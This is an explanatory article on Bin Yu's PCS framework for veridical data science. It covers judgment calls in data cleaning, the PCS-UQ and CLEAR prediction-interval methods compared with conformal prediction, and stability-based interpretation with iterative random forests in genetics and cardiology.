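# Bin Yu's veridical data science and the PCS framework for trustworthy machine learning

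## Who is Bin Yu, and what are predictability, computability and stability?

Bin Yu is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on how to tell whether a conclusion drawn from data deserves trust. Her answer is the PCS framework, named after its three principles. Roughly, predictability means that a result passes a check against reality, computability means that the analysis is feasible to run and to check, and stability means that the conclusion holds up under reasonable changes to the data, the methods and the human choices behind it. Yu calls data analysis that follows these principles "veridical data science". Veridical means truthful, and she applies the word both to the conclusions and to the analyst's account of how they were reached.

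Yu studied mathematics at Peking University and received her doctorate in statistics from Berkeley in 1990. She joined the Berkeley faculty in 1993 and spent two years at Bell Labs at the end of the 1990s. Around then, the statistician Leo Breiman, an older colleague, encouraged her to take up machine learning, as Yu and Barter (2024) recount in the *Acknowledgments* of their textbook. She now holds posts in statistics, computer science and computational biology, according to the University of Waterloo's *Bin Yu*, and is a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. The PCS framework developed over about a decade. Yu's *Stability* (2013) argued for stability, one of the three principles. Yu and Kumbier's *Veridical Data Science* (2020) combined all three with a workflow and a documentation standard. The textbook, also called *Veridical Data Science* (2024), which Yu wrote with her former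 student Rebecca Barter, teaches the method through worked projects and came out of a doctoral class that Yu had taught for 15 years.

### The replication problem and judgment calls

Yu developed the framework in response to the replication crisis of the early 2010s, when scientists in several fields found that they could not reproduce published results. The figures she cites most come from the drug companies Amgen and Bayer, which tried to repeat major findings in preclinical cancer research, the laboratory work that precedes trials in people. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) reports that the companies' researchers succeeded with only 11 to 25% of the findings. A laboratory finding can fail to replicate for many reasons, including contaminated materials and bad luck, so these figures do not show that the data analysis was at fault.

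In a 2022 study, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke, Alexander Wuttke and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same data and asked them whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. In the *Conclusion* of their textbook, Yu and Barter stress that some teams found large negative effects and others large positive ones. Chance in the sampling cannot explain why the teams disagreed, because they all had the same data.

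The differences lay in a long series of what Yu calls judgment calls, which are defensible human choices in an analysis, such as how to treat missing values, that another competent analyst might make differently. Many are too small for anyone to notice. Yu gives an example from brain imaging, where an experimenter might keep a volunteer in the scanner for two hours, or for ten minutes more or less. That choice doesn't change how the brain works, so findings about the brain should not depend on it. Yu and Barter admit that they must have made many judgment calls in their own book without realising it.

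### Six stages of an analysis

These choices arise throughout what Yu calls the data science life cycle, which runs from the first conversation about a problem to the final write-up. Rewolinski and Yu divide it into six stages and follow one medical example through them. The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American physicians and researchers, wanted to know which children with a head injury could safely go without a CT scan. Scans can detect dangerous brain injuries, but they use ionising radiation, and by one recent estimate about one in 313 head scans given to children leads to a cancer. Only about 5% of the scans find an injury.

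1. **Problem formulation and data collection.** Analysts turn a practical question into one that data can answer, then find or gather the data. PECARN had clinicians in 25 emergency departments fill in a standard form for each child.
2. **Data cleaning and exploration.** Analysts decide what to do about entries that are missing, impossible or contradictory. In PECARN's data the code 92 means "not applicable", so it is the right entry for the location of a wound that a child does not have. A blank in the same box may mean that someone forgot to fill it in.
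3. **Looking for structure.** Analysts may group similar cases or compress many variables into a few. This stage is optional, and PECARN skipped it.
4. **Predictive modelling.** PECARN chose a decision tree with only a few steps, because emergency doctors have to apply it quickly and explain it to patients.
5. **Evaluation.** Analysts look for ways in which they may be fooling themselves. One suggestion is to show experts fake results beside the real ones and see whether they can tell which make sense.
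6. **Communication.** PECARN published its paper, its data and its forms. It did not publish the code for cleaning and modelling, so outsiders have trouble evaluating the choices it made there.

In practice analysts go back and forth between the stages, since a strange pattern in a chart often sends them back to the cleaning.

### The three principles

Predictability requires a model or finding to pass a check against reality, usually by predicting data it has not seen. Yu and Barter illustrate this with facial recognition software that developers had trained mainly on pictures of light-skinned people. The software was substantially less accurate for people with darker skin. Testing it on unused pictures from the same collection would have done little to expose the fault, because they would have had the same skew. The test data have to resemble the setting in which people will use the result.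 When there is no known outcome to predict, as when sorting patients into groups, an analyst can check the groups against expert knowledge or see whether they reappear in data held back for testing.

Yu and Barter acknowledge that this check is limited, because data held back from the original collection can provide only internal validation and cannot replace a test on real future cases. In the book's preface, they give the example of an analyst who finds risk factors for hospital readmission in American records. The analyst would still need to show that these factors hold for European patients before using them in Europe.

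Computability requires that an analysis be feasible to run and check. It covers speed and memory, as well as simulations in which an analyst creates artificial data that resembles the real data but has a known answer, then tests whether the method recovers that answer. The principle matters all the more because the other checks multiply the work. Refitting one model on 100 altered copies of each of 19 datasets takes 1,900 fits, which is easy for a simple regression but infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train.

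Stability requires that a conclusion hold up under reasonable changes to data, methods and human choices. Yu calls each deliberate change a perturbation. In 2013 she defined stability more narrowly, as the robustness of a statistical conclusion to "appropriate perturbations to data". She added that the term has a definite meaning only once the analyst has named an aim and a kind of perturbation. A model's predictions may be stable while the list of variables it relies on is not.

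The brain-imaging work in the same paper shows how that happens. Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley recorded brain activity while three people watched film clips. For each small cube of brain tissue, about a millimetre across, the researchers built a model to predict the signal from some 26,000 features of the film. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that selects a short list of features by setting most coefficients to zero, and tuned it by cross-validation, which picks the setting that best predicts data left out of the fitting. The models predicted well, but the scientific question was which features drive each patch of brain, and the Lasso's selections were too unstable to answer it. Yu and Chinghway Lim therefore added a measure of stability to the tuning. Across more than 2,000 cubes, the new models used 60% fewer features and lost only 1.3% in predictive performance. The two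 sets of models had nearly the same prediction scores, but a neuroscientist would have drawn quite different conclusions from them. A stable list may still be wrong if the same bias affects every version of the data.

### From sampling chance to human choices

Statisticians worried about stability long before Yu did. Their standard tool is the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. For example, an analyst with a dataset of 1,000 patients draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some patients appear two or three times and others not at all. The analyst recomputes the result on this new sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results estimates how much the original result would vary by chance if the dataset had included different patients.

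The bootstrap normally starts from one cleaned dataset, so every sample reflects the same cleaning decisions, and the spread across samples leaves out the variation that other decisions would have caused. Similarly, machine learning practitioners compare many algorithms, but in *Producing the Final Prediction Results*, a later chapter of the textbook, Yu and Barter point out that they usually train them all on a single version of the data. The PCS framework keeps the bootstrap and adds other perturbations, such as a second reasonable way of cleaning the data, a different algorithm, or patient records from another country. Yu's group has since built prediction intervals based on this broader notion of uncertainty.

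Yu presents the PCS framework as a merger of two traditions. In a well-known 2001 essay, Breiman divided statisticians into "two cultures". Most assumed that a particular random process had generated their data and drew conclusions about that process. A minority, closer to machine learning, treated the process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. Yu takes predictability and computability from machine learning and stability from statistics, and she calls the combination "one culture" in a slide heading (Yu (2025)). In slides from the year before, she requires the conclusions of every analysis to "capture reality" and be stable to human judgment calls from start to finish, and adds that this needs a protocol for quality control (Yu (2024)).

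The result of a stability check therefore depends on which perturbations count as "reasonable." An analyst who wanted a stable result could test only the mildest changes. Yu and Barter concede that even deciding which sources of uncertainty to examine is a judgment call. Their safeguard is documentation that combines written explanation with code and charts. Yu and Kumbier set it out in six steps, from the question to the interpretation of the results. The analyst must record each choice and the reason for it, which perturbations seemed reasonable for the problem, and how the results changed under each. A reader can then dispute a choice or rerun the analysis with a different one. This is looser than preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Rewolinski and Yu prefer the PCS approach because it leaves room for unexpected findings if strong evidence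 supports them. However, it relies on someone reading the record, and it cannot capture choices the analyst never noticed.

### Nineteen versions of one dataset

Rewolinski and Yu tried to measure how much cleaning decisions matter compared with chance variation in sampling. They did this in a graduate statistics course that Yu taught at Berkeley in spring 2025. The first project was to clean the PECARN head-injury data, which cover more than 43,000 children and 125 variables. All the students had the same documentation and advice from a pediatric emergency doctor. Of the 57 students, 19 allowed the researchers to use their cleaned datasets.

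The datasets differed a great deal. Some students kept less than 20% of the variables, and others discarded nearly a third of the children. One typical problem was that some children's recorded Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness, did not match the sum of its three subscores. A student could drop the child from the dataset or replace the number, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

Rewolinski and Yu then applied PECARN's own decision rule, unchanged, to all 19 datasets. It recommends a scan for children with an altered mental state or signs of certain skull fractures, and every student had kept the variables it needs. The false negative rate, which reflects the injuries that the rule misses, ranged from 0.05% in one student's data to 0.38% in another's. Because the rule was the same each time, the difference came entirely from which children the students had kept and which values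 they had filled in. The researchers also drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's dataset. The rate varied between students by the same order of magnitude as it did between bootstrap samples. Its variance between students was larger than its variance across any single student's bootstrap samples, partly because of a few large outliers.

A false negative rate is normally the share of injured children whom a rule misses, but Rewolinski and Yu do not define their denominator. By that definition, a rate of 0.05% would require at least 2,000 children with serious brain injuries, close to one in twenty of the children in the data, which seems far too many. The figures look more like shares of a larger group, perhaps all the children, so quoting them as the chance that the rule misses an injured child would probably be wrong. The comparison between the two spreads does not depend on which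 group is the denominator.

In a further test, the model could vary too. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 70% of each student's data and tested it on the rest. The model recommended a scan whenever the estimated probability of a serious injury exceeded 1 in 313, the estimated cancer risk from the scan. Four of the datasets needed more cleaning first because they still had gaps that the method could not handle. This time Rewolinski and Yu compared interquartile ranges, the width of the middle half of the results, which outliers hardly affect. The range between students was wider than the bootstrap range in 14 of the 19 datasets. This result is probably better evidence than the earlier one, since a few unusual datasets could not have produced it.

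The implications for professional analysts are less clear. These were students on the first project of a course, and some of their decisions may have been plain mistakes, which would not count as judgment calls under Yu's definition. An experienced medical statistician might never discard a third of the patients. Rewolinski and Yu do not report removing unreasonable datasets before they measured the spread. The 19 were also volunteers, who may have been more careful than the 38 classmates whose work is missing, or just more relaxed about sharing it. On the other hand, everyone had the same teacher and clinical advice, which probably made their choices more alike than those of unconnected teams. The study shows that cleaning decisions can shift a result about as much as sampling chance does in a real, well-documented medical dataset. The 73 teams in Breznau's study are a better guide to the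 size of the effect among experienced researchers, though those teams also chose their own models, so their disagreement cannot be attributed to cleaning alone.

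## How does the framework measure uncertainty, and how well does it work?

Rewolinski and Yu found that cleaning decisions can move a result about as much as sampling chance does, so an error bar that reflects only chance will be too short. Yu's group has tried to build a more complete error bar for predictions with a method called PCS-UQ (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification). Abhineet Agarwal, Michael Xiao and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and revised it in 2026. For each new case, it gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time, such as 90%.

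### Coverage and conformal prediction

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. High coverage is easy to get with very wide intervals. For example, a range from zero to a billion dollars would contain the sale price of almost every house. The aim is to reach the target coverage with intervals short enough to be useful.

The best-known way of doing this is conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate intervals on held-out data. Many predictive models produce a rough measure of confidence. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to correct this "(often wrong) heuristic notion of uncertainty", as Jessica (2023) explains in *using predictions from arbitrary models to get tighter confidence intervals*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog.

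Split conformal prediction is the simplest form of conformal prediction. An analyst fits a model to one part of the data and uses it to predict the rest, called the calibration set. Suppose this set contains 99 houses. The analyst ranks the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is $40,000, every new house gets an interval from $40,000 below its predicted price to $40,000 above it. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the analyst takes the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

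If the new house comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that the cases were equally likely to come in any order. It works for any model, since a bad one produces large errors and therefore wide intervals. It fails if the new houses differ from the old ones, for example because the market has crashed.

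The guarantee holds only on average, though. Suppose that 80% of houses are cheap and 20% are expensive. Intervals that cover 95% of the cheap houses but only 70% of the expensive ones still have 90% coverage overall, so the overall figure overstates how reliable they are for expensive houses. Split conformal prediction is prone to this problem because it gives every house an interval of the same width. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, with limited data and no assumptions about their distribution, no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case unless its intervals are infinitely wide. In practice, researchers try to get close to that guarantee.

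### How PCS-UQ builds an interval

PCS-UQ gives wider intervals to the cases on which its models disagree. It has four steps.

1. The analyst trains several algorithms, such as linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network, and keeps those that best predict held-out data. Yu calls this the prediction check.
2. The analyst refits the surviving algorithms on many bootstrap samples, which produces hundreds of slightly different models.
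3. Each of these models predicts the new case. The median of the predictions is the main estimate. For a 90% interval, the 5th and 95th percentiles form the uncalibrated ends.
4. The analyst stretches the interval by a factor γ, the same for every case, until the intervals reach the target coverage on data that the models have not seen. A bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the cases, so the analyst can use those for this step and does not have to set any aside.

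If m is the median prediction for a case and l and u are the lower and upper percentiles, the final interval is:

[m − γ(m − l), m + γ(u − m)]

Suppose two houses each have a median predicted price of $300,000. House A's percentiles are $280,000 and $330,000, while house B's are $295,000 and $310,000, perhaps because the data include many houses similar to B. Stretching the intervals with γ = 1.5 gives $270,000 to $345,000 for A and $292,500 to $315,000 for B. This widens A's interval by $25,000 and B's by only $7,500.

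Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), a common conformal method, instead estimates the ends of each interval directly and then moves each end outward by a fixed amount. Moving each end by 10 would give 270 to 340 for A and 285 to 320 for B. Both intervals grow by 20, which more than doubles the width of B's. Stretching is the better choice if disagreement between the models is a good guide to how wrong they are. But if the models agree about house B because they all make the same mistake, stretching will leave its interval too short.

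Yu and Barter's textbook describes a broader version that begins with data cleaning. An analyst might fill in missing values in three ways and try five algorithms on each resulting dataset, which makes 15 combinations. Keeping the best three and refitting each on 100 bootstrap samples would give 300 models. The spread of their predictions would reflect cleaning and modelling choices as well as chance.

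Yu and Kumbier also proposed a form of hypothesis testing based on the same idea. The analyst simulates data in which the effect of interest is absent, applies the same perturbations to the real and simulated data, and checks whether the results clearly differ. This replaces a single p-value with a comparison between two sets of results, though it still depends on a believable simulation of data without the effect.

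### Results on public datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested PCS-UQ on 17 public regression datasets, on topics such as house prices and concrete strength. PCS-UQ and the conformal methods all reached the target of 90% coverage. The PCS-UQ intervals were 10 to 20% shorter than those from split conformal prediction and from Studentized conformal prediction, which trains a second model to predict the size of the error and adjusts the interval width to match.

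PCS-UQ's advantage over the jackknife+-after-bootstrap was only 5%. Like PCS-UQ, that method refits a model on bootstrap samples and calibrates it on the cases left out. In her September 2025 lecture, *Veridical Data Science*, Yu had put the gain over the best conformal method at about 20%, but her list of regression baselines did not include the jackknife+-after-bootstrap. Much of the gain over split conformal prediction probably comes from bootstrapping and using all the data, rather than from anything specific to PCS.

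The results for subgroups matter more to someone who has to act on a single prediction. In a comparison of low-income and high-income areas using Miami house prices, PCS-UQ and Studentized conformal prediction both adapted their interval widths to the group, and PCS-UQ had the shorter intervals. Split conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage. No theorem guarantees that PCS-UQ will do as well for other subgroups.

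For classification, the output is a set of possible labels instead of an interval, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. Across six tabular datasets, the PCS-UQ sets were about 20% smaller than those of the best conformal method, and PCS-UQ did better on five of the six.

Images are a harder test of computability. To avoid refitting a deep neural network hundreds of times, Yu's group tried three shortcuts that perturb one trained network: switching off some of its units ("dropout"), adding random noise to its weights, and training simple classifiers on the outputs of randomly chosen layers. The table gives the average number of labels per set and the run time, both from the lecture slides. RAPS is the conformal method that produced the smallest sets.

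| Method | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 6.5 labels, 2 min | 10.6 labels, 3 min | 11.2 labels, 3 min |
| PCS-UQ, full bootstrap | 3.7 labels, 350 min | 8.3 labels, 2,000 min | 8.8 labels, 2,500 min |
| PCS-UQ, dropout | 4.4 labels, 4 min | 9.8 labels, 5 min | 9.8 labels, 4 min |
| PCS-UQ, added noise | 4.2 labels, 3 min | 9.4 labels, 5 min | 9.6 labels, 3 min |
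| PCS-UQ, random layers | 4.1 labels, 10 min | 9.1 labels, 25 min | 9.3 labels, 30 min |

The full method gave sets 43% smaller than RAPS on CIFAR-100 and a little over 20% smaller on the other two, but it took more than 40 hours on Places365. The version that adds noise took about as long as RAPS and still reduced the sets by 35%, 11% and 14%, so it looks like the practical choice. However, all these experiments used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, so they give little indication of how much compute either version would need for a large language model.

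### How much of the framework did the tests cover?

The main argument for PCS-UQ is that it includes uncertainty that other methods ignore. Yet its default setting keeps only the best algorithm after the prediction check, and the benchmarks start from one cleaned version of each dataset, so the resulting intervals reflect little besides the bootstrap. Most of the judgment calls that Yu worries about, including the cleaning decisions her students disagreed on, have no direct effect on the intervals' width. The experiments are good evidence that PCS-UQ is a useful way to make prediction intervals, but they only weakly support the claim that the wider framework measures uncertainty across the whole data science life cycle.

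Keeping one algorithm also goes against the advice of some other statisticians. Given many possible models, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, prefer to combine them in a larger model, average their predictions or use them all at once. Averaging can keep some of the disagreement between models that selection discards. But a bad model adds useless disagreement, and Yu's group got poor results from a majority-vote method that merged the results of all the algorithms without a prediction check.

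The comparison with conformal prediction also slightly favors PCS-UQ. The "oracle" baselines use one algorithm across all the datasets, while PCS-UQ selects an algorithm for each. Some of the difference in interval width may come from better-chosen algorithms. It would be fairer to pick the best algorithm for each dataset and then apply split conformal prediction to it.

A modified version of PCS-UQ, whose calibration is a form of split conformal prediction, also has a mathematical guarantee. Like other conformal guarantees, it requires exchangeability. The standard version uses its data more freely and lacks a proof of coverage, but it reached the target in the tests, which is decent evidence for similar datasets.

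### CLEAR and the problem of noise

Another weakness of PCS-UQ is that the spread of its models' predictions can shrink even when outcomes remain unpredictable. Suppose two identical houses sell for different prices because one seller was in a hurry. With enough data, the models would all learn the average price of such a house, and the spread of their predictions would shrink towards zero while sale prices varied as much as ever. A large γ can make up for this on average, but it cannot show which houses have the most unpredictable prices.

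Statisticians call the variation in the sale prices aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty that comes from limited data and knowledge epistemic uncertainty. CLEAR, a follow-up method from Azizi and colleagues, a team that includes Yu, estimates them separately and gives each its own scaling factor:

prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric uncertainty + γ₂ × epistemic uncertainty)

The epistemic part comes from a PCS ensemble. For the aleatoric part, the researchers train a model on the prediction errors to estimate how widely they scatter for each kind of case. They try more than 4,000 ratios between the two factors. For each ratio, they find the smallest scale that reaches the target coverage, then choose the ratio that scores best on a measure that penalises both wide intervals and misses.

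The team tested CLEAR on 17 regression datasets at 95% coverage. After they rescaled every method to the same coverage, PCS intervals were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and intervals from a bootstrapped version of CQR were 28.3% wider. CLEAR did best on 15 of the 17 datasets. But intervals from a third baseline, which modelled the scatter of the errors around the PCS prediction and had no separate epistemic term, were only 3% wider. So most of the improvement over CQR seems to come from modelling the errors instead of the raw outcomes, not from the second scaling factor.

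The second factor may still be worth having for unusual cases. In simulations, the baseline without it had coverage that was too low where data were sparse. PCS intervals had slightly low coverage where data were plentiful and were much too wide where data were sparse. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to the target throughout, which would matter more to the buyer of an unusual house than a 3% difference in average width.

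The main CLEAR benchmarks also skip data cleaning. The exception is a case study of house prices in Ames, Iowa, which runs the full PCS procedure with several ways of preparing the data. With only two features of each house, CLEAR's intervals averaged about $95,000 wide, compared with $108,000 for PCS. With all of the roughly 80 features, the averages were about $56,000 and $58,000. In both settings, the two methods' intervals covered between 87% and 89% of prices, slightly below the 90% target.

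When the researchers cut the Ames training data to a fifth, CLEAR shifted nearly all the weight to the epistemic part, as one would hope. The chosen ratio was 100, the largest the search allowed, so its exact value means little. Azizi and colleagues also warn that the two factors could overfit when the calibration set is small, though all of their calibration sets had at least 150 cases.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

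One objection to the whole framework, including its many uses that never produce a prediction interval, is that choosing what to perturb is a judgment call, as Yu and Barter concede. A critic can add strange perturbations until a sound result no longer holds, and the result's author can use only mild ones. In her lecture, Yu calls the framework "necessarily vague" so that people who know the subject can devise suitable checks. She asks analysts to weigh the options using prior knowledge, within the time and computing power they have.

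For prediction intervals, calibration limits the harm from poorly chosen perturbations. If the perturbations are too mild, the models agree too closely and the raw intervals cover too few cases. Calibration then widens the intervals by raising the scaling factor γ. Some intervals may still be too wide or too narrow relative to others, but their average coverage should be about right.

This kind of correction is not possible for a question like the one in Breznau's study, whether immigration reduces support for social policies, because nobody has a held-out set of true answers to calibrate against. The reported range therefore depends entirely on the perturbations the analyst thought of. If two honest analysts choose differently, readers cannot tell from the documentation who chose better. A partial remedy is to collect the choices that independent analysts make, as Breznau's study and Yu's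 class did. This takes a lot of work, and people with the same training may share the same blind spots.

Multiverse analysis faces the same difficulty. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel proposed it in 2016 to show how far a finding depends on choices that researchers usually don't report. An analyst lists the reasonable options at each step, runs the analysis for every combination and reports all the results. Three ways to handle missing values, two definitions of the outcome and four sets of control variables make 24 analyses.

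PCS adds a prediction check, which removes combinations that predict poorly before they can widen the range. This is an advantage when the goal is prediction, but it helps less with cause and effect, because a model can predict well while attributing an effect to the wrong cause. The check can also favour bad data cleaning, because an analyst who discards the difficult cases will get better predictions on the rest. Comparing cleaning choices fairly therefore requires testing them all on the same cases. A multiverse analysis avoids these problems by keeping every combination, but it gives a silly analysis as much weight as a sensible one.

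Other statisticians have published fairly little about the framework, and some of it concerns teaching. Yuval and Yoav Benjamini reviewed the textbook favourably in the *Harvard Data Science Review* and judged it suitable for students at all levels. Gelman and colleagues discuss veridical data science more briefly, as a name for the general problem of combining data, subject knowledge, modelling and computation, and call fitting these steps into a general theory "an ongoing challenge". In their own work they do not assume that they have listed every possible model, and they usually avoid assigning probabilities to the candidates. The same caution applies to PCS, because surviving 18 of 20 perturbations does not make a conclusion 90% likely to be true.

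### Errors that every version shares

The other objection is that perturbations can't expose an error they leave unchanged. Suppose some house buyers pay part of the price in cash and never report it. Some recorded prices will then be too low in every cleaned version of the sales records, every bootstrap sample, and the test data. The intervals could cover exactly 90% of the recorded prices and still be poor guides to what people paid. Agreement between the models would also make the analyst more confident, even though it wouldn't make the estimates more accurate.

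Yu can reply that stability was never meant to work alone, since the framework also asks for a check against reality. In her lecture she calls PCS a "practical prerequisite" for causal conclusions, which implies that such conclusions need more than PCS. She also acknowledges in the slides that PCS-UQ calibration assumes the validation data are a good proxy for future data. Splitting the data by time or by group would not reveal the missing cash, but it can test part of that assumption, since a model trained on older sales may fail on recent ones.

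*Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), another post on Gelman's blog, is sceptical for a related reason. It argues that localised effects tend to be very noisy, so it is unrealistic to expect "theory-free inference" to give stable estimates. It recommends modelling the process behind the outcome and measuring the steps in between, for instance by recording the size of a tumour instead of only whether a cancer drug succeeded. This is compatible with PCS, but it focuses on better measurement, which may fix an estimate that a stability check would only show to be fragile.

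Gelman and colleagues likewise call measurement "crucial but often neglected" and suggest modelling the gap between what researchers recorded and what they wanted to know. That requires an estimate of the gap's size, which usually has to come from outside the dataset. For the house prices, someone would have to ask a sample of buyers what they really paid.

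## When can an explanation of a model be trusted?

A prediction interval shows how far off a prediction might be, but not why the model made it. Doctors, scientists and regulators often want the reason too, and an explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right. By 2019, researchers were using "interpretation" for so many things, from heat maps to equations, that it was hard to compare them. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which Yu co-wrote, proposed a definition and three tests. It defines interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

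### Three tests of an explanation

One way to get an explanation is to build a model that people can read. For example, one model estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat using only seven if-then rules, which researchers derived from the records of 12,586 patients. A doctor can follow every step, but a model this simple may miss complicated patterns. The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and analyse it afterwards, which Murdoch and colleagues call post hoc interpretation. The analysis doesn't make the predictions less accurate, but it may misdescribe the model.

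The three tests are known as PDR. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the explanation reflects what the model learned. Relevance is whether the explanation is useful to its audience.

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead someone who acts on it. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die, so that hospitals could prioritize those at highest risk. The type of model they chose let them plot each feature's contribution separately. The plot for asthma showed that it lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had treated these patients aggressively and more of them survived. The plot had high descriptive accuracy because the model had learned this pattern, and it was useful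 to the researchers checking the model. But a doctor who used it to decide whom to admit would have given asthma patients lower priority.

Now suppose a hospital used a neural network instead, and a separate program explained its predictions. If the network gave a patient a low risk score because of asthma but the program attributed the score to age, the explanation would lack descriptive accuracy, even though the network might still predict well.

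The asthma case also shows a limit of the tests. The pattern was real in the hospital records, so a model that relied on it could do well on unused records from the same hospitals. The researchers caught the problem because they knew enough medicine to find the result odd. Murdoch and colleagues treat causal claims separately. They say that an interpretation can suggest a cause, but that fully validating it requires experiments.

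They also consider stability a prerequisite for trusting any interpretation. In one example, neuroscientists wanted to picture what makes individual brain cells in macaques respond. They fitted 18 different models to the recordings and looked for an image that was consistent across all of them, since a pattern that appears in only one model probably reflects that model rather than the brain.

### How iterative random forest finds combinations

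Iterative random forest (iRF) is the Yu group's best-known attempt to build stability into an explanation. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues designed it for genetics, where several molecules often have to act together (*iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, 2017). Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 100,000 genetic variants already form about five billion pairs.

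The iterative random forest (iRF) method starts from a random forest, which trains hundreds of decision trees on different bootstrap samples and combines their predictions. At each branch, a tree considers only a few randomly chosen features.

1. It fits an ordinary random forest and scores each feature by how much it helps to separate the two classes, such as active and inactive stretches of DNA.
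2. It fits a new forest in which features with higher scores are more likely to come up for consideration at each branch. It repeats this several times, so the trees come to rely on a steadier set of features.
3. It looks for features that often appear together on the path from the top of a tree to a prediction. To do this cheaply, it picks a few cases at random and keeps only the features that their paths share. If three paths contain A, B and C, then A, B and D, then A, B and E, the combination A and B survives.
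4. It refits the final forest on new bootstrap samples, usually between 10 and 30, and repeats the search on each. The stability score of a combination is the share of samples in which it turns up.

In simulations with a known answer, iRF often recovered rules involving up to eight features, whereas an ordinary random forest rarely found combinations of more than two.

The stability score is probably somewhat too high. iRF learns the feature weights from the full dataset and uses the same weights for every bootstrap sample, so the score doesn't reflect how the weights would vary from sample to sample. Two features can also appear on the same decision path because each matters separately. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF does not distinguish this from a true interaction, in which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

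### Fruit flies and RNA splicing

Basu and colleagues first tried iRF on fruit-fly embryos, using data on the proteins attached to 7,809 stretches of DNA to predict which stretches were active enhancers, which help to switch genes on. The forest's score on unused data was about the same after five rounds of reweighting as after one, but its explanations changed a good deal. The first forest produced no three-way combinations with a stability score above 0.5, and the fifth produced nine. For one of these combinations, up to 60% of the stretches were active when all three proteins were abundant, compared with under 10% when one of the three was scarce.

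iRF also found 20 stable pairs of proteins, and earlier studies had already reported physical interactions for 80% of them. This is encouraging, but its significance depends on how many of the other possible pairs also appear in the literature. The dataset covered 23 of these proteins, which make 253 pairs, and biologists have studied some of them intensively for decades.

In the other test, iRF predicted which segments of a gene's RNA copy human cells would keep during splicing, when the cell cuts and rejoins that copy before using it. Here reweighting did improve the predictions, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.44 for an ordinary random forest to 0.51. This area is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. iRF also picked out a six-way combination from more than 100 billion possibilities, though that combination appeared in only half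 of the bootstrap samples. Basu and colleagues presented their new combinations as hypotheses for biologists to test.

### From a weak prediction to a heart experiment

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested iRF in a study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, they looked for epistasis, or non-additive interactions between gene variants. Yu led the work with Euan Ashley, a cardiologist at Stanford.

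The team first tried to predict the disease itself, but the accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, according to Tang's slides, *Towards reliable experimental recommendations of gene-gene interactions*. Many people with the disease have no diagnosis, so the labels were unreliable. The researchers switched to predicting the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber, which they measured from scans of 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

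They cut 15 million genetic variants to 1,405 with standard tests of one variant at a time. They then used lo-siRF, a version of iRF for weak signals, to separate people with high heart mass from people with low heart mass, leaving out everyone in between. To check that the results did not depend on the cutoff, they repeated the analysis with the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25%, and kept only the findings that appeared each time.

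Even on this easier task, accuracy was only about 55%, slightly higher than with the other methods they tried. An explanation of a model that barely predicts is hard to trust. Murdoch and colleagues had allowed researchers to interpret such models if they checked the interpretation by other means, such as a further experiment.

The heart team did two such checks. Before the experiments, they showed their cardiology experts three lists of genes and interactions: the top-ranked ones, some from the middle of the ranking, and a random selection. The experts picked the top-ranked list. The other two lists were sensible negative controls, but both experts co-authored the study, and a single guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. The top list also included *TTN*, a gene that any heart specialist would recognise. The experts' choice therefore supports the list as a whole more than the new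 interactions on it.

The laboratory experiments are much stronger evidence. Ashley says in Kay's *Behind the Science* (2026) that the only way to establish causality is to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". The researchers grew heart muscle cells from two lines of stem cells, one from a patient with the disease and one from a healthy person. They silenced three genes (*CCDC141*, *IGF1R* and *TTN*) separately, then *CCDC141* together with each of the others, and photographed the cells as they flowed through a narrow channel.

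In healthy cells, silencing *IGF1R* reduced median cell size by 6.6%, and silencing *CCDC141* had no effect. Silencing both reduced it by 9.3%, more than the sum of the separate effects. In diseased cells, the reductions were 5.3% and 3.2% separately and 8.5% together, exactly the sum. Wang and colleagues' statistical test still rejected a purely additive effect in both lines, and silencing both genes shrank large cells more than small ones, which a median can hide. The journal version, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), still describes the interactions as non-additive, though the median sizes support this more clearly in healthy cells.

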